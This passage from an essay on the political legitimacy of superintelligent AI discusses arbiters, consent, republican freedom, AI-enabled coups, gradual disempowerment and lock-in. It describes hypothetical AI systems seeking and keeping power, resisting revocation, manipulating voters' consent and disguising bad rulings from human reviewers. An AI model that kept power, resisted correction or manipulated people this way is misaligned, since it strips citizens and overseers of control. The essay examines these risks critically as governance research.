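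Drafting a constitution can give a machine power even though others have to adopt the draft. If people can only accept or reject a single draft, they may accept anything better than what they have. If the town rates its present rules at 40 out of 100, a drafter could get a constitution worth 41 adopted when one worth 90 was possible. Competing drafts, or a right to amend, would reduce this power. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends making rules for AI in institutions that people already accept, with public input, plainly stated reasons, scheduled amendments and a right to petition for changes and get an answer. A machine-written constitution could go through the same steps.

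Yudkowsky's Sysop was mainly an enforcer, though it would have had to interpret the rights it enforced. The harder question is whether a superintelligence should be the arbiter.

### The case for letting it draw the line

Applying the all-affected principle requires foreseeing whom a decision will affect, and people are bad at this. A superintelligence could trace the effects much further and estimate how much each person had at stake. It would have no property or trade of its own to protect. It would also treat one person as it had treated another the year before, whereas the U.S. Supreme Court reversed itself on the flag salute within three years.

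*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) considers much the same case for AI government, that an AI sees more, judges more consistently and has no interests of its own. It finds some truth in each point but rejects the conclusion. What an AI notices depends on its training, and its judgements have not been tested through the laws and customs by which societies learned which errors matter. If it governed, its developers and operators would hold the power to correct mistakes. A better-built AI might overcome some of these problems, but it would still face the paper's main objection, which is that being able to detect errors does not give it the right to choose which ones a society should act on.

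Consistency is also worth less than it seems, since the Supreme Court's reversal on the flag salute corrected a mistake.

An AI does not need selfish motives to have a stake in who decides. In *Problems of Transhumanism*, the sociologist James Hughes (2010) quotes the futurist Michael Anissimov, who argued that humans evolved to be corrupted by power because rulers gained by rewarding allies and punishing enemies. He thought an AI built without selfish motives could be immune. That may be right about bribes and favouritism, but an AI that cared only about protecting rights would still have a reason to keep its power, since it could protect more rights with it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* cites a proof by Turner and colleagues that, under certain conditions, the best strategies tend to involve gaining and keeping power. An arbiter with that tendency would have a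 stake in every dispute about its own authority.

### Democrats and technocrats

Hughes describes a split among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, and traces it to the Enlightenment. Mill argued that free people generally know their own interests best, while Voltaire said he would rather obey one lion than two hundred rats of his own species. Frederick II of Prussia and other "enlightened despots" claimed to rule for their subjects' good, and some did promote education and religious tolerance.

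In surveys of World Transhumanist Association members in 2005 and 2007, a third did not agree that multi-party democracies with civil liberties were the best of the existing political systems. This doesn't mean that a third wanted a machine to rule them. Hughes also quotes Max More and Peter Thiel, who distrusted democracy because they wanted less government of any kind.

Hughes classed Yudkowsky among the technocrats. Yudkowsky had written that raising a hundred million dollars was vastly easier than achieving global political change, and Hughes took him to be urging humanity to give up governing itself. Hughes compared coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to a Communist party that claims to know the workers' real interests. The danger is real, because in both cases a person's protest can count as evidence that she doesn't understand what she wants. The comparison is less fair to Yudkowsky's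 intentions, since he refused to write his own politics into the machine and expected people to take over from it eventually.

Hughes wanted to use technology to make citizens better at governing themselves, by improving their thinking and giving them AI assistants. This would keep the AI as an adviser. It would also weaken the argument from foresight, because people with good advice could foresee most of what the arbiter could.

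Even critics of democracy can object to AI lawmakers. Arandjelović, in *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, thinks that most voters are too ignorant to vote well and wants to replace democracy with a mixed constitution. People would vote on some matters, expert bodies would decide others, and randomly chosen citizens might decide still others. Yet he firmly rejects letting AI make laws, at least unless it is sentient, because political decisions involve value judgements that nobody can reduce to a formal system. This reason is weaker than it looks, since an AI can learn to make judgements from examples without anyone writing down the rules. But he also insists that any government's legitimacy must come from the people it governs. He would let citizens call a referendum to suspend the normal authorities in an emergency, a safeguard that doesn't depend on what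 AI can learn.

### The last word

A machine that decides only which matters are private, and leaves all the actual choices to people, can still determine outcomes. Suppose there are a hundred contested matters, and in forty of them the majority wants one thing and the person concerned wants another. The machine determines the outcome of all forty by assigning each to the majority or to the person. If it can predict what each side will choose, it can also predict the result of each assignment before making it.

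Even if a superintelligence had no preference about the results, somebody would have to choose the principle it applies, because people disagree about which one is correct. Arandjelović calls the recognition of a right to privacy a decision rather than the expression of an objective truth. Someone who believes in objective moral truths still needs a way to decide whether the machine has found them. If a second arbiter checks the machine, somebody has to check that arbiter. A majority that decides which matters are subject to majority rule sets the limits of its own power, but if each person decides for herself, anyone can declare her taxes a private matter.

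Constitutional courts have the same difficulty. In May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the European Union's Court of Justice had exceeded its powers by approving a European Central Bank bond-buying programme. Each court claimed the right to decide the limits of the Union's authority, and no higher court could settle the dispute.

National parliaments can also object when they think the Union is legislating on something better left to its members. If their objections reach a third of the available votes, the European Commission must review its proposal, but it can still decide to go ahead. In 2012, objections from twelve parliaments reached this threshold over a draft law on the right to strike. The Commission did not accept their objection, but it withdrew the draft, saying the law lacked support among governments. As *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*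 explains, the objections succeeded only because the politics already favoured withdrawal.

Most constitutions handle the regress of who decides who decides by making it circular. Judges can strike down laws, politicians appoint the judges, voters replace the politicians, and a large enough majority can amend the constitution that the judges interpret. No one has permanent final authority, and everyone needs other people's cooperation to enforce a decision. A single machine that both interpreted and enforced the rules would break the circle, because it would need no one else's cooperation. If a superintelligence is the arbiter, something else should therefore enforce its rulings, and people should be able to overturn them.

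### "What makes you boss?"

The American philosopher David Estlund gives the best-known argument against the idea that knowledge brings a right to rule. Estlund (2009) points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that we have good reason to defer to a doctor, but her right to operate on us comes mainly from our consent, not her expertise. Most people have never consented to their government, so a ruler who claims authority because she knows best needs some further principle to connect knowledge to authority. Estlund calls inferring authority directly from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy.

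In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund tested the principle that whoever knows best may rule. Under that principle, we would only have to decide whether Catholicism was correct to know whether Catholics had a right to rule, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide. Estlund thinks expertise can justify power only if a wide range of reasonable people, including people who are mistaken, could accept the claim to expertise. Objections from the crazy or vicious don't count.

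He still gives knowledge a role. Tossing a coin would be as fair as holding an election, and much cheaper, but nobody thinks a coin toss could justify a law. He models democracy on the jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials visibly tend to reach the right answer. Democracy also needs some tendency to reach right answers, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate method available.

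In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replied that majorities often want to boss people around. He gave the example of a panel of economists that blocked a tariff, which would mostly be stopping the majority from bossing consumers. He added on Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us." In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund accepted that a majority bosses people too and that some bosses are legitimate. Caplan's example supports a narrow role for a machine, which could veto invasions of private life but not make laws. The machine would still need some definition of private life.

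Another critic, Mulligan, argues that Estlund's test would rule out democracy and every other plausible system along with rule by experts, because reasonable people object to all of them. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund has not blocked every case for rule by experts, but offers a more modest point in his favour. The way people decide can change their options, so voters' second-best choice from a good set may be better than the experts' best choice from a poor one. For example, a town might keep to a strict water ration that it had voted for, though the same ration would fail if a machine imposed it.

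A superintelligence could pass part of Estlund's test. If it had predicted floods correctly for twenty years, no reasonable person would deny that it was an expert on floods, and a Catholic and an atheist could both trust its prediction of whose fields a dam would flood. They would have much less reason to trust it on whether a believer's distress at her neighbour's blasphemy counted as harm. Allocating decisions requires both kinds of judgement. A constitution could accept the machine's factual findings unless someone disproved them, and leave people to decide what counts as harm.

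*Authority and Expertise* argues that experts have no general authority if working out what they require is as hard as judging the matter oneself, or if different citizens have reason to follow different experts. A superintelligence could solve the first problem by giving very clear instructions, but the second would remain if two citizens relied on different machines that disagreed.

Part of Estlund's theory might support the machine's claim to authority. He holds that if it would be wrong for someone to refuse consent to an authority, she can be bound as if she had agreed. He calls this "normative consent" and thinks people would owe it to a decent jury system. Someone could argue that they also owe it to an arbiter that would prevent thousands of unjust rulings. But refusing is wrong only if a reasonable person could see how good the arbiter was, so the argument still depends on public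 acceptability. Estlund also defends normative consent only as a basis for duties to obey, not for force or other invasive acts. It might therefore oblige Ann to respect a ruling without giving the machine any right to shut down her computers.

### A kind master is still a master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people living under a superintelligence would be unfree even if it never made a bad ruling. He relies on the republican idea of freedom, which, as *Digital Domination* (2025) explains, developed in response to Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative and positive liberty. On the negative view, a person is free if nobody interferes with her. Republicans such as Philip Pettit say she is free only if nobody dominates her, meaning that nobody can interfere arbitrarily in her choices. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces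 its holder to follow the interests of the people it affects, as those people see them.

A slave whose owner never gives an order suffers no interference but is still unfree. Taxing a citizen interferes with her, but it need not dominate her if she and others can effectively challenge the tax.

Sparrow applies this to a friendly superintelligence. It might interfere only for our good, but so might a benevolent dictator. It would be better if it first asked what we wanted and then carried out our wishes, but republicans want power to be "hostage to reason", and Sparrow stresses the word "hostage". A government must justify itself to its citizens, and if they remain unconvinced, they must be able to check it and ultimately overthrow it. People who worry about superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one. We would then live like the pets of a kind owner, free to run about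 the house for as long as the owner allowed it. We would also fail what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow concludes that if research might really produce a superintelligence, concern for freedom is a strong reason to stop it.

His argument covers advisers as well as rulers and enforcers. He thinks superior intelligence itself brings power, so an adviser that could take over whenever it wished would also dominate us. This part of his argument depends on whether engineers could confine an adviser, which is a factual question.

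In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), the philosopher Morgan Luck replies that the same reasoning would oblige us to hope that God doesn't exist. Even a perfectly good God could interfere in our choices, and we could not overthrow him or deal with him as an equal. This will trouble people who want there to be a God, but a consistent republican could accept it.

Luck also imagines that humanity, made decadent by new technology, decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one version, humanity's AI can't act against human interests, and in another, the AI prevents the slaughter. The second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates people in it. Luck infers that we should want "optimal" freedom, which allows someone to dominate us for the right reasons. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must hold some arbitrary power over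 their children because removing it would deprive children of too much good care.

However, the alien case doesn't require a master with general discretion. An enforcer that could only prevent mass killing would have saved the aliens just as well, and people could have set that limit themselves. Parents are a poor model too, since courts can remove an abused child and most children grow up. Luck admits that he is not particularly confident a friendly AI would be the right kind of master.

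### Would consent, revocation or fixed rules help?

If everyone agreed to the machine's authority, it would have permission to rule, but this wouldn't limit what it may do afterwards, and people born later would never have agreed. A patient's consent protects her because she can withdraw it before the operation and choose another doctor. The republican objection would be much weaker if people could likewise withdraw their consent to the machine's rule and choose an alternative.

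A clause in the constitution would not be enough to ensure that a superintelligence gave up power. Rome could appoint a dictator in an emergency for at most six months, to preserve the existing order. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that this arrangement worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than other Romans, lived among them, and would have suffered if he had refused to go. None of these conditions would hold for a superintelligence.

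The machine's powers could also grow without it breaking any rule. A legislature that saw it perform well in one field might vote to give it another. In a pandemic it might exceed its mandate and save so many lives that people forgave it. And because most problems overlap, it could usually argue that a related matter fell within its mandate.

An expiry date would help, because the machine's authority would end unless people voted to renew it. But if it ran the hospitals and the water supply and nobody else remembered how to, even unhappy voters would renew it. They would need to keep a working alternative, perhaps by having each region manage without the machine for a few weeks every year. The test would be expensive, but it would show whether people could still revoke the machine's authority. A machine willing to resist would ignore the expiry date, and anyone with sole control of an off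 switch could use it to threaten everyone else.

Sparrow grants that people would be free if rules the AI could not change really prevented it from acting against their interests. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something with such limits on its desires would be a true agent. A fixed idea of people's interests might also turn out to be wrong. Luck has a good answer to the doubt about agency, which is that a decent person cannot form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun but is no less an agent.

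It also matters whether people can change the rules. If they can and the machine can't, its power resembles that of an official bound by law. If nobody can, people remain bound by the decisions of whoever wrote them. Someone also has to interpret the rules, and a machine that interpreted them itself could change their meaning without changing the text.

Sparrow's demand may be too strict, since human checks also depend on what people are willing to do. An army could overthrow most governments, and citizens are safe largely because soldiers would refuse to take part. If those citizens still count as free, a superintelligence's good character must also matter to whether people are free under it. But a coup needs thousands of people to cooperate, any of whom may refuse, whereas a single superintelligence has only its own character to restrain it. Several systems with different designers, each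 able to block the others, would be more like an army, provided they didn't all share the same flaw.

### Checking what nobody understands

People can judge some experts without following their reasoning. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can often tell from an authority's record whether it does this. Most citizens couldn't set interest rates, but legislators can check whether a central bank met its inflation target, question its governors and replace them.

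*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that such checks would fail together under a superintelligence. Suppose a central bank faces three independent checks, each with a 20 per cent chance of missing an abuse. All three would miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). But if all three depend on overseers understanding what the bank is doing, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the overseers don't understand, all three would miss it 20 per cent of the time. A superintelligence's record would also be hard to judge, because its actions would change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it, and because it could anticipate and influence the measures people used to assess it.

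The paper distinguishes two reasons why people may not understand a machine. One is opacity, which better tools or an order to disclose could fix. COMPAS, for example, was opaque because its maker claimed a trade secret. The other is incomprehensibility, which means no human could follow the machine's reasoning even with full access to it. If a superintelligence governs well because it thinks in ways we can't, forcing it to use only arguments we can follow would remove some of its advantage.

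This drawback may be acceptable in an arbiter. The machine could use any reasoning to predict floods, but it would have to justify each ruling on who decides in terms that Ann and her town could assess. Human reviewers could then examine a random sample of those rulings. If one ruling in a thousand were seriously wrong, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If reviewers recognised only a tenth of the bad rulings they read, they would need a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance of catching one. If the machine could make every bad ruling look sound, no sample would be large enough.

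The paper finds that a superintelligence with limited powers fails at least four of its six tests. According to the paper, better institutions might fix two of the failures, the tendency of the machine's powers to grow and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two, that citizens can't follow the ruler's reasons and can't effectively contest its power, would require new political theory. One objection is that tests drawn from democratic theory are bound to reject such a ruler. The author replies that existing institutions get mixed results on them. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that someone who cares only about good results should accept the tests.

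### Consent from people it can persuade

A superintelligence would probably be very good at persuasion, so people might vote to give it any role it asked for. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes domination as depending less on who benefits than on whether someone's influence over another person's choices is legitimate. One of its examples is deliberate misinformation in a political campaign. A superintelligence might not need to lie, because it could choose the true facts and the moment most likely to win over each voter.

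Suppose a town often votes on proposals to give its machine more power, and half of them would be good for the town. Without the machine's influence, voters approve 70 per cent of the good proposals and 30 per cent of the bad ones, so a proposal that passes has a 70 per cent chance of being good. If the machine campaigns for every proposal and raises those figures to 98 and 96 per cent, that chance falls to about 51 per cent (98/194). Voters now approve nearly every proposal, but their approval is only weak evidence that a proposal is good. A machine that argued only for good proposals would make the votes more informative, but voters couldn't tell from their agreement on a proposal which kind of machine they had.

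Consent also gives permission, even when the person has chosen badly. If a patient agrees to a pointless operation, the surgeon may perform it. But her permission is void if he got it by exploiting her fear of death. A teacher who convinces a pupil with a sound proof, by contrast, hasn't manipulated her. One reasonable test of whether a machine has manipulated voters is whether they would still agree after learning how it chose its arguments and what it left out.

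People could write the ballot question themselves and forbid the machine to campaign about its own powers, though it could still answer factual questions. Systems from rival developers could argue the other side. A second vote a year later would show whether voters still agreed. None of these measures would be enough if the machine tried to get round them, and equally skilled persuaders might confuse voters rather than inform them. The machine could also win people over without campaigning, by doing its existing job well. That is a fair way to earn trust, as long as people can still judge how well it is doing. Votes on its role should therefore begin early, while people still have other institutions to compare it with.

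## Would democracy survive the arrival of superintelligence?

A vote on a machine's powers matters only while voters can enforce the result. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a 2026 essay, forecasts that voters would probably lose this ability once an artificial superintelligence (ASI) existed, even one that did exactly what its controllers wanted. Liberal democracy here means the rule of law, limits on government power, and citizens with a vote. It depends on a balance of power in which no single bad actor can do too much damage. The essay argues that a superintelligence would end that balance whether a democracy or a dictatorship built it.

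### Democracy by permission

Suppose DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture DARPA's data centres, the machine defeats the army. If Congress orders DARPA to hand the machine over, DARPA can refuse, and Congress has even fewer ways to enforce its order than the president had. From then on, democracy lasts only as long as the person who controls the machine allows it. The same could happen at any organisation that built a superintelligence first.

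The argument has four premises:

- Some person or small group will control the superintelligence.
- Nobody else will have an AI, or a combination of AIs, that can stop it.
- It will be able to defeat any army, police force or popular uprising.
- No safeguard will restrict its controllers before they gain this power.

If all four are true, democracy exists only with the controllers' permission. They might leave it alone, so it wouldn't necessarily end. The essay still counts this arrangement as a dictatorship in fact if not in name, and Sparrow, who thinks a kind master is still a master, would presumably agree. Whether people would still hold elections is a separate question that depends on what the controllers want.

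A "strong default" also requires every premise to be very likely. If each were 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). For the conclusion to be 90 per cent likely, each would have to be about 97 per cent likely. But democracy wouldn't necessarily be safe if a premise were false. For example, if the first is false because the machine obeys nobody, voters don't control it either.

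Some recent evidence suggests that few people would control a superintelligence. The most capable AI models need supercomputers, and the essay's author notes that the hardware gets more expensive with each generation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes leading AI research as controlled by a handful of corporations, with support from investors and government agencies. According to *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025), some AI companies already limit which of their own technical staff can use their next systems, as a security measure. Fisher worries that one person could eventually have sole access without anyone else knowing. This is much weaker evidence that one group would have no rivals, since several companies in both the United States and China are competing.

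The essay's premise that a superintelligence would defeat every army is a forecast that nobody can yet test. The essay relies on the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about an AI that turns against humanity. That argument also applies here, because an obedient AI with the same abilities would be just as dangerous to its controller's enemies.

The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) reports that this prediction has not come true, and warns that it would be naive to expect the legal order to adapt to superintelligence by itself. People have adopted AI agents before settling how the law should bind them, which supports the fourth premise, although they could still settle this later.

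Rights might survive even if democracy does not. The essay's author cares more about property and personal liberty than about the vote, and a ruler could in principle protect property and liberty while abolishing the vote. One reader of the essay argues that a superintelligence could steer public opinion to any result it wanted without breaking a law. Elections would then continue, with every legal right intact, but the superintelligence would determine their results.

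### A coup without soldiers

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group uses AI to seize power without the cooperation of the thousands of people who would have to help, or at least stand aside, in a coup today. This could happen before anyone builds a superintelligence, since it requires only AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials.

The end of democracy might begin lawfully. An army automates its drones, then its logistics and eventually its ground forces, because machines cost less and rival armies are doing the same. Ministries and police forces also replace staff with machines. The new systems obey whoever is in charge, or perhaps someone else, if an engineer has secretly trained them to be loyal to that person. Then that person orders them to occupy parliament and arrest the judges. They obey, and afterwards watch the population for signs of resistance and do the work of anyone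 who goes on strike.

Fisher lists the human restraints that would disappear. Most soldiers won't fire on civilians, especially their own. Officials resign, leak documents or quietly disobey. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, treated a warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm, and Fisher doubts that an AI built to obey would do the same. Tyrants also tend to surround themselves with mediocre people, because the most capable often refuse to serve them, but a tyrant with AI could have both loyalty and talent.

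AI also makes a coup easier to keep secret. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, each of whom independently has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. It stays secret about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). If AI does the officers' work and the plot needs only five people, it stays secret about 77 per cent of the time. Real officers watch what the others do, so coups succeed more often than the first figure suggests, but a smaller plot is still much easier to hide.

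Courts and legislatures could also become too slow to keep up. Fisher points out that if AI made society change ten times as fast, a president's four-year term would contain forty years' worth of change. A two-year lawsuit would then feel like one that takes twenty.

The likelihood of such a coup depends on how much of the state is automated by then. A leader with human soldiers still needs their cooperation, however good the software is. Fisher forecast in May 2025 that robots would rival the best humans within a few years. If this proves too optimistic, human refusal will remain a check for longer. A plotter must also trust the machines, because replacing human soldiers removes the people best able to stop the machines if they turn out to have goals of their own. That risk ought to deter a careful plotter, but would-be dictators are often willing to take such risks.

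### Losing influence without a coup

Citizens could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their people partly because people vote, and partly because states need them as taxpayers, workers, officials and soldiers. They think this need may matter more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because no state has ever been without it. States that wanted productive workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even autocracies had to educate their people to compete, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies within two generations.

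They describe how AI could remove this need in small steps. Firms that hand work and decisions to AI outcompete firms that don't, so less of the economy's income goes to workers. The state collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from wages. It automates its offices because the machines are faster, and its police and army because other states are automating theirs. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Elections continue, but governments face fewer and fewer consequences for ignoring voters.

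If citizens' work supplies 80 per cent of a government's revenue, a general strike that halves their output costs the government 40 per cent of its income, and it has to negotiate. If AI companies supply 95 per cent of the revenue and citizens the other 5, the same strike costs the government only 2.5 per cent, even though the strikers have the same legal rights as before.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. But Norway was already a democracy when it discovered its oil, and it still is. Pensioners do little paid work and don't fight in wars, yet politicians in most democracies are careful not to offend them, because they vote. This suggests that elections have some influence on governments by themselves. Still, Norway needs its workers and soldiers,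 and pensioners live among younger people who expect to be old one day. No country has yet shown that votes alone can keep a government responsive when nobody's labour matters.

An obvious remedy is to tax the AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues support redistribution but warn that citizens who once paid for the state would then depend on it for their living, giving the government leverage over them just as they lost their leverage over the government. Similarly, letting the state protect people from manipulative AI content would give officials more power over what voters read. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

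By one measure, the loss of political power that Kulveit and colleagues describe had barely started when they wrote. Labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that share should fall a long way as AI takes over more work. A falling share wouldn't prove that citizens had lost political power, but a steady one would be evidence against the claim that they were losing it because AI was replacing their labour. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how complicated laws have become.

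Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in this story hardly react. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out strikes, protest movements, new laws and changes of heart. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People also act on what they expect, so just as a bank can fail because its customers think it will, the expectation of superintelligence could cause great upheaval before anyone builds it. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

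He is right that a long, quiet decline is only one possibility. But Kulveit and colleagues did ask whether people would notice and resist. They answered that people might not manage to, because companies that profit from AI would use the profits to influence politics and public opinion. The disagreement is largely about timing. Workers can bargain for lasting protections if they mobilise while firms and armies still need them, but once they are replaceable, they may be just as angry and have nothing to bargain with. An upheaval needn't favour democracy either, since frightened voters sometimes support leaders who promise to suspend it.

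### How long would the new regime last?

Past dictatorships ended for reasons that technology might remove. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a hypothetical Stalin who could upload his mind or train an AI to closely imitate him. He could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later ruler could also design citizens who sincerely loved the regime, and would hardly need to spy on them. People could edit their own minds to make a religious or political conviction unshakeable. A single dominant power would face no invasion, and once scientists had discovered nearly everything, no new invention would upset its plans.

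These would all be causes of lock-in. Forethought takes its definition of the term from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run form goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. So lock-in is a matter of degree and allows further change. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might keep changing for centuries, but the range of likely futures would already be narrower.

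A regime can become permanent even if it isn't at first. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a short period of entrenchment turns into a longer one. If a world government has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting a century is about 13 per cent (0.98¹⁰⁰). But if it keeps improving its surveillance and succession plans, so that the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, the yearly risks never total more than 20 percentage points, and the government has about an 82 per cent chance of never falling.

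The answer changes completely if some risk remains that the regime can't reduce. Even if that risk were only 0.1 per cent a year, the regime would almost certainly fall within ten thousand years. Forethought argues that the main sources of such risks could disappear, and considers it reasonably likely that one power will come to dominate the world in the decades after AI matches humans at most tasks. It also expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) over how good the long-term future will be. Both forecasts rest more on judgement than on measurement.

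The same tools could preserve a democracy. An AI could enforce regular elections, free speech and a ban on torture, and leave everything else to the voters. Two countries could bind themselves to such rules by treaty, if each could inspect the other's military AIs and confirm that they would obey the treaty. The essay on liberal democracy describes a dilemma, because locking in today's system would prevent people from ever adopting a better one. That is a strong objection to freezing a whole constitution, but a fairly weak one to permanently protecting people's ability to change it.

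A democracy is harder to lock in than a dictatorship because an AI guarding it will make more mistakes. An AI guarding a dictator's wishes can treat every challenge to them as hostile, but an AI guarding a democracy has to let the government lose an election, let protesters block a road, and perhaps let voters amend the rules, while still recognising an attempt to abolish voting.

### Would rivals keep each other honest?

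Some readers of the 2026 essay doubt that anyone would be the only one to have a superintelligence. They suggest that several AIs might balance one another, and that each might warn voters when another was manipulating them. The author accepts that this could work under two demanding conditions. Control of AI would have to be widespread at every stage, and no new generation of AI could be strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one.

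Suppose one company has a million copies of a new AI, each a match for five copies of the older one. If everyone else together runs eight million older copies, they have an eight-to-five advantage over the company. But they lose if each new copy is a match for ten older ones, if they fail to act together, or if the new AI finds a flaw that lets it disable all the older copies at once.

A balance of power between countries isn't enough to preserve democracy within them. If the American and Chinese governments each had a superintelligence that the other couldn't defeat, each could still be a dictatorship at home. Forethought notes that a country could lock in its own regime without increasing its share of world power. For democracy to survive, a country needs rival owners of superintelligence, some of them outside the government's control. But spreading powerful AI among many owners also gives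 more people the chance to misuse it.

Another reader points out that Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and didn't take over the United States. This reader expects the builders of a superintelligence to hand it to the government, or the government to take control first, and mentions Anthropic's Glasswing project, which set out to fix software vulnerabilities that the company might have exploited. Glasswing shows that a company can use a dangerous capability responsibly, at least when the public is watching. But Oppenheimer couldn't have taken over, because a bomb can't govern a country and he would have needed thousands of armed followers. Handing a superintelligence to the government also just makes the president the person nobody can stop. The same reader, who isn't American, adds that more than 95 per cent of humanity would then have no say in what followed.

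### Machines that refuse

If human soldiers protect democracy by refusing illegal orders, AI soldiers could do the same. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey the law even when breaking it would serve the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces this idea to the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. An employee has her own duty to obey the law, so her employer can't profit by having her break it. An employer could get around this rule by using an AI agent that had no such duty. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that agents will obey the law before giving them any public power.

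This proposal is the one most directly relevant to coups. If a general ordered an army of law-following machines to arrest a parliament, every copy would refuse, whereas human soldiers might be divided. But because the copies are alike, a legal argument that persuaded one of them that the coup was a lawful emergency measure would probably persuade them all. Anyone who can retrain the machines can also remove their refusal, so no single office should be able to retrain them.

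Law-following AI upholds bad laws too, such as West Virginia's compulsory flag salute. A leader who controls the legislature can also change the law first so that their orders are legal. One answer is to have AI refuse a few kinds of orders whatever the law says, such as orders to use force against a court or cancel an election. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account of law-following AI only a first step.

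The 2026 essay considers a superintelligence that protects liberal democracy itself, but points out that a machine that resisted every change to this goal would also resist corrections from its makers. One reader suggests first building an obedient AI researcher and having it design the protector. This might produce a better design but, as another reader replies, people would first have to trust the researcher and whoever gives it orders.

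### More oversight, or more time

Fisher would use AI to strengthen the institutions that check the executive. A legislature has too few staff to review everything a government does, and a court hears only the cases that people bring. With AI, both could examine far more, while humans kept the final decisions. He wants designers to assume that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and to build checks that would still work if that happens.

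Overseers must also be able to stop the abuses they find. In Fisher's account, a committee has power because other people carry out its decisions or tell it when someone ignores them. If a president controlled the only AI army, a court with excellent AI auditors could detect an attempt to abolish it but could not stop it. The court would need physical control over the machines. For instance, military AIs might accept an order to deploy inside the country only if the legislature and the court had each approved it with their own cryptographic key. That would be slow in an emergency, and the designers would have to make sure that no one could bypass the keys.

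To counter gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, restricting what AI systems may own, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect the limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps. Companies have a strong reason to evade a limit that greatly reduces their profits, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind countries that don't. They are also unsure whether direct democracy would help, because it would leave the state more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion.

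Slow progress in AI would make a coup less likely, because rivals could keep up, courts could hear cases, and legislatures could require safeguards before anyone had overwhelming power. It wouldn't prevent people from gradually losing influence, which could happen over decades without a sudden jump in AI's abilities, but it would give them longer to act while governments still needed them. Workers could strike to demand a share in the ownership of AI, or a rule that the army's machines can't operate without court authorization. Their grandchildren might still be able to vote but no longer be able to put pressure on the government by striking.

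## Who should have a say before superintelligence is built?

People can bargain over superintelligence only before someone has it, and the early writers on friendly AI disagreed about whether the public should take part. In May 2003 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), the small organisation where Yudkowsky worked, had made a fundamental error by neglecting politics.

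Hibbard expected the Singularity to change who held power, and he expected those who already had it to foresee this and try to steer the change. Even if a researcher wanted her breakthrough to serve everyone, she would publish it, sell it or have produced it for an employer, and a government might seize it. The most powerful AI would then run on a five-billion-dollar computer owned by a company or a state. A company would give the AI the goal of making profit, and a government would give it the goal of gaining political and military power. Hibbard thought that only a public movement could force these organisations to protect everyone's interests, by getting governments to regulate AI and set up an agency to monitor its development. He compared such regulation to the rules that stop companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting the environment.

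He also thought the Institute's guidelines were too vague to constrain such owners. They used words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" without strictly defining them, so a company could define them to suit itself.

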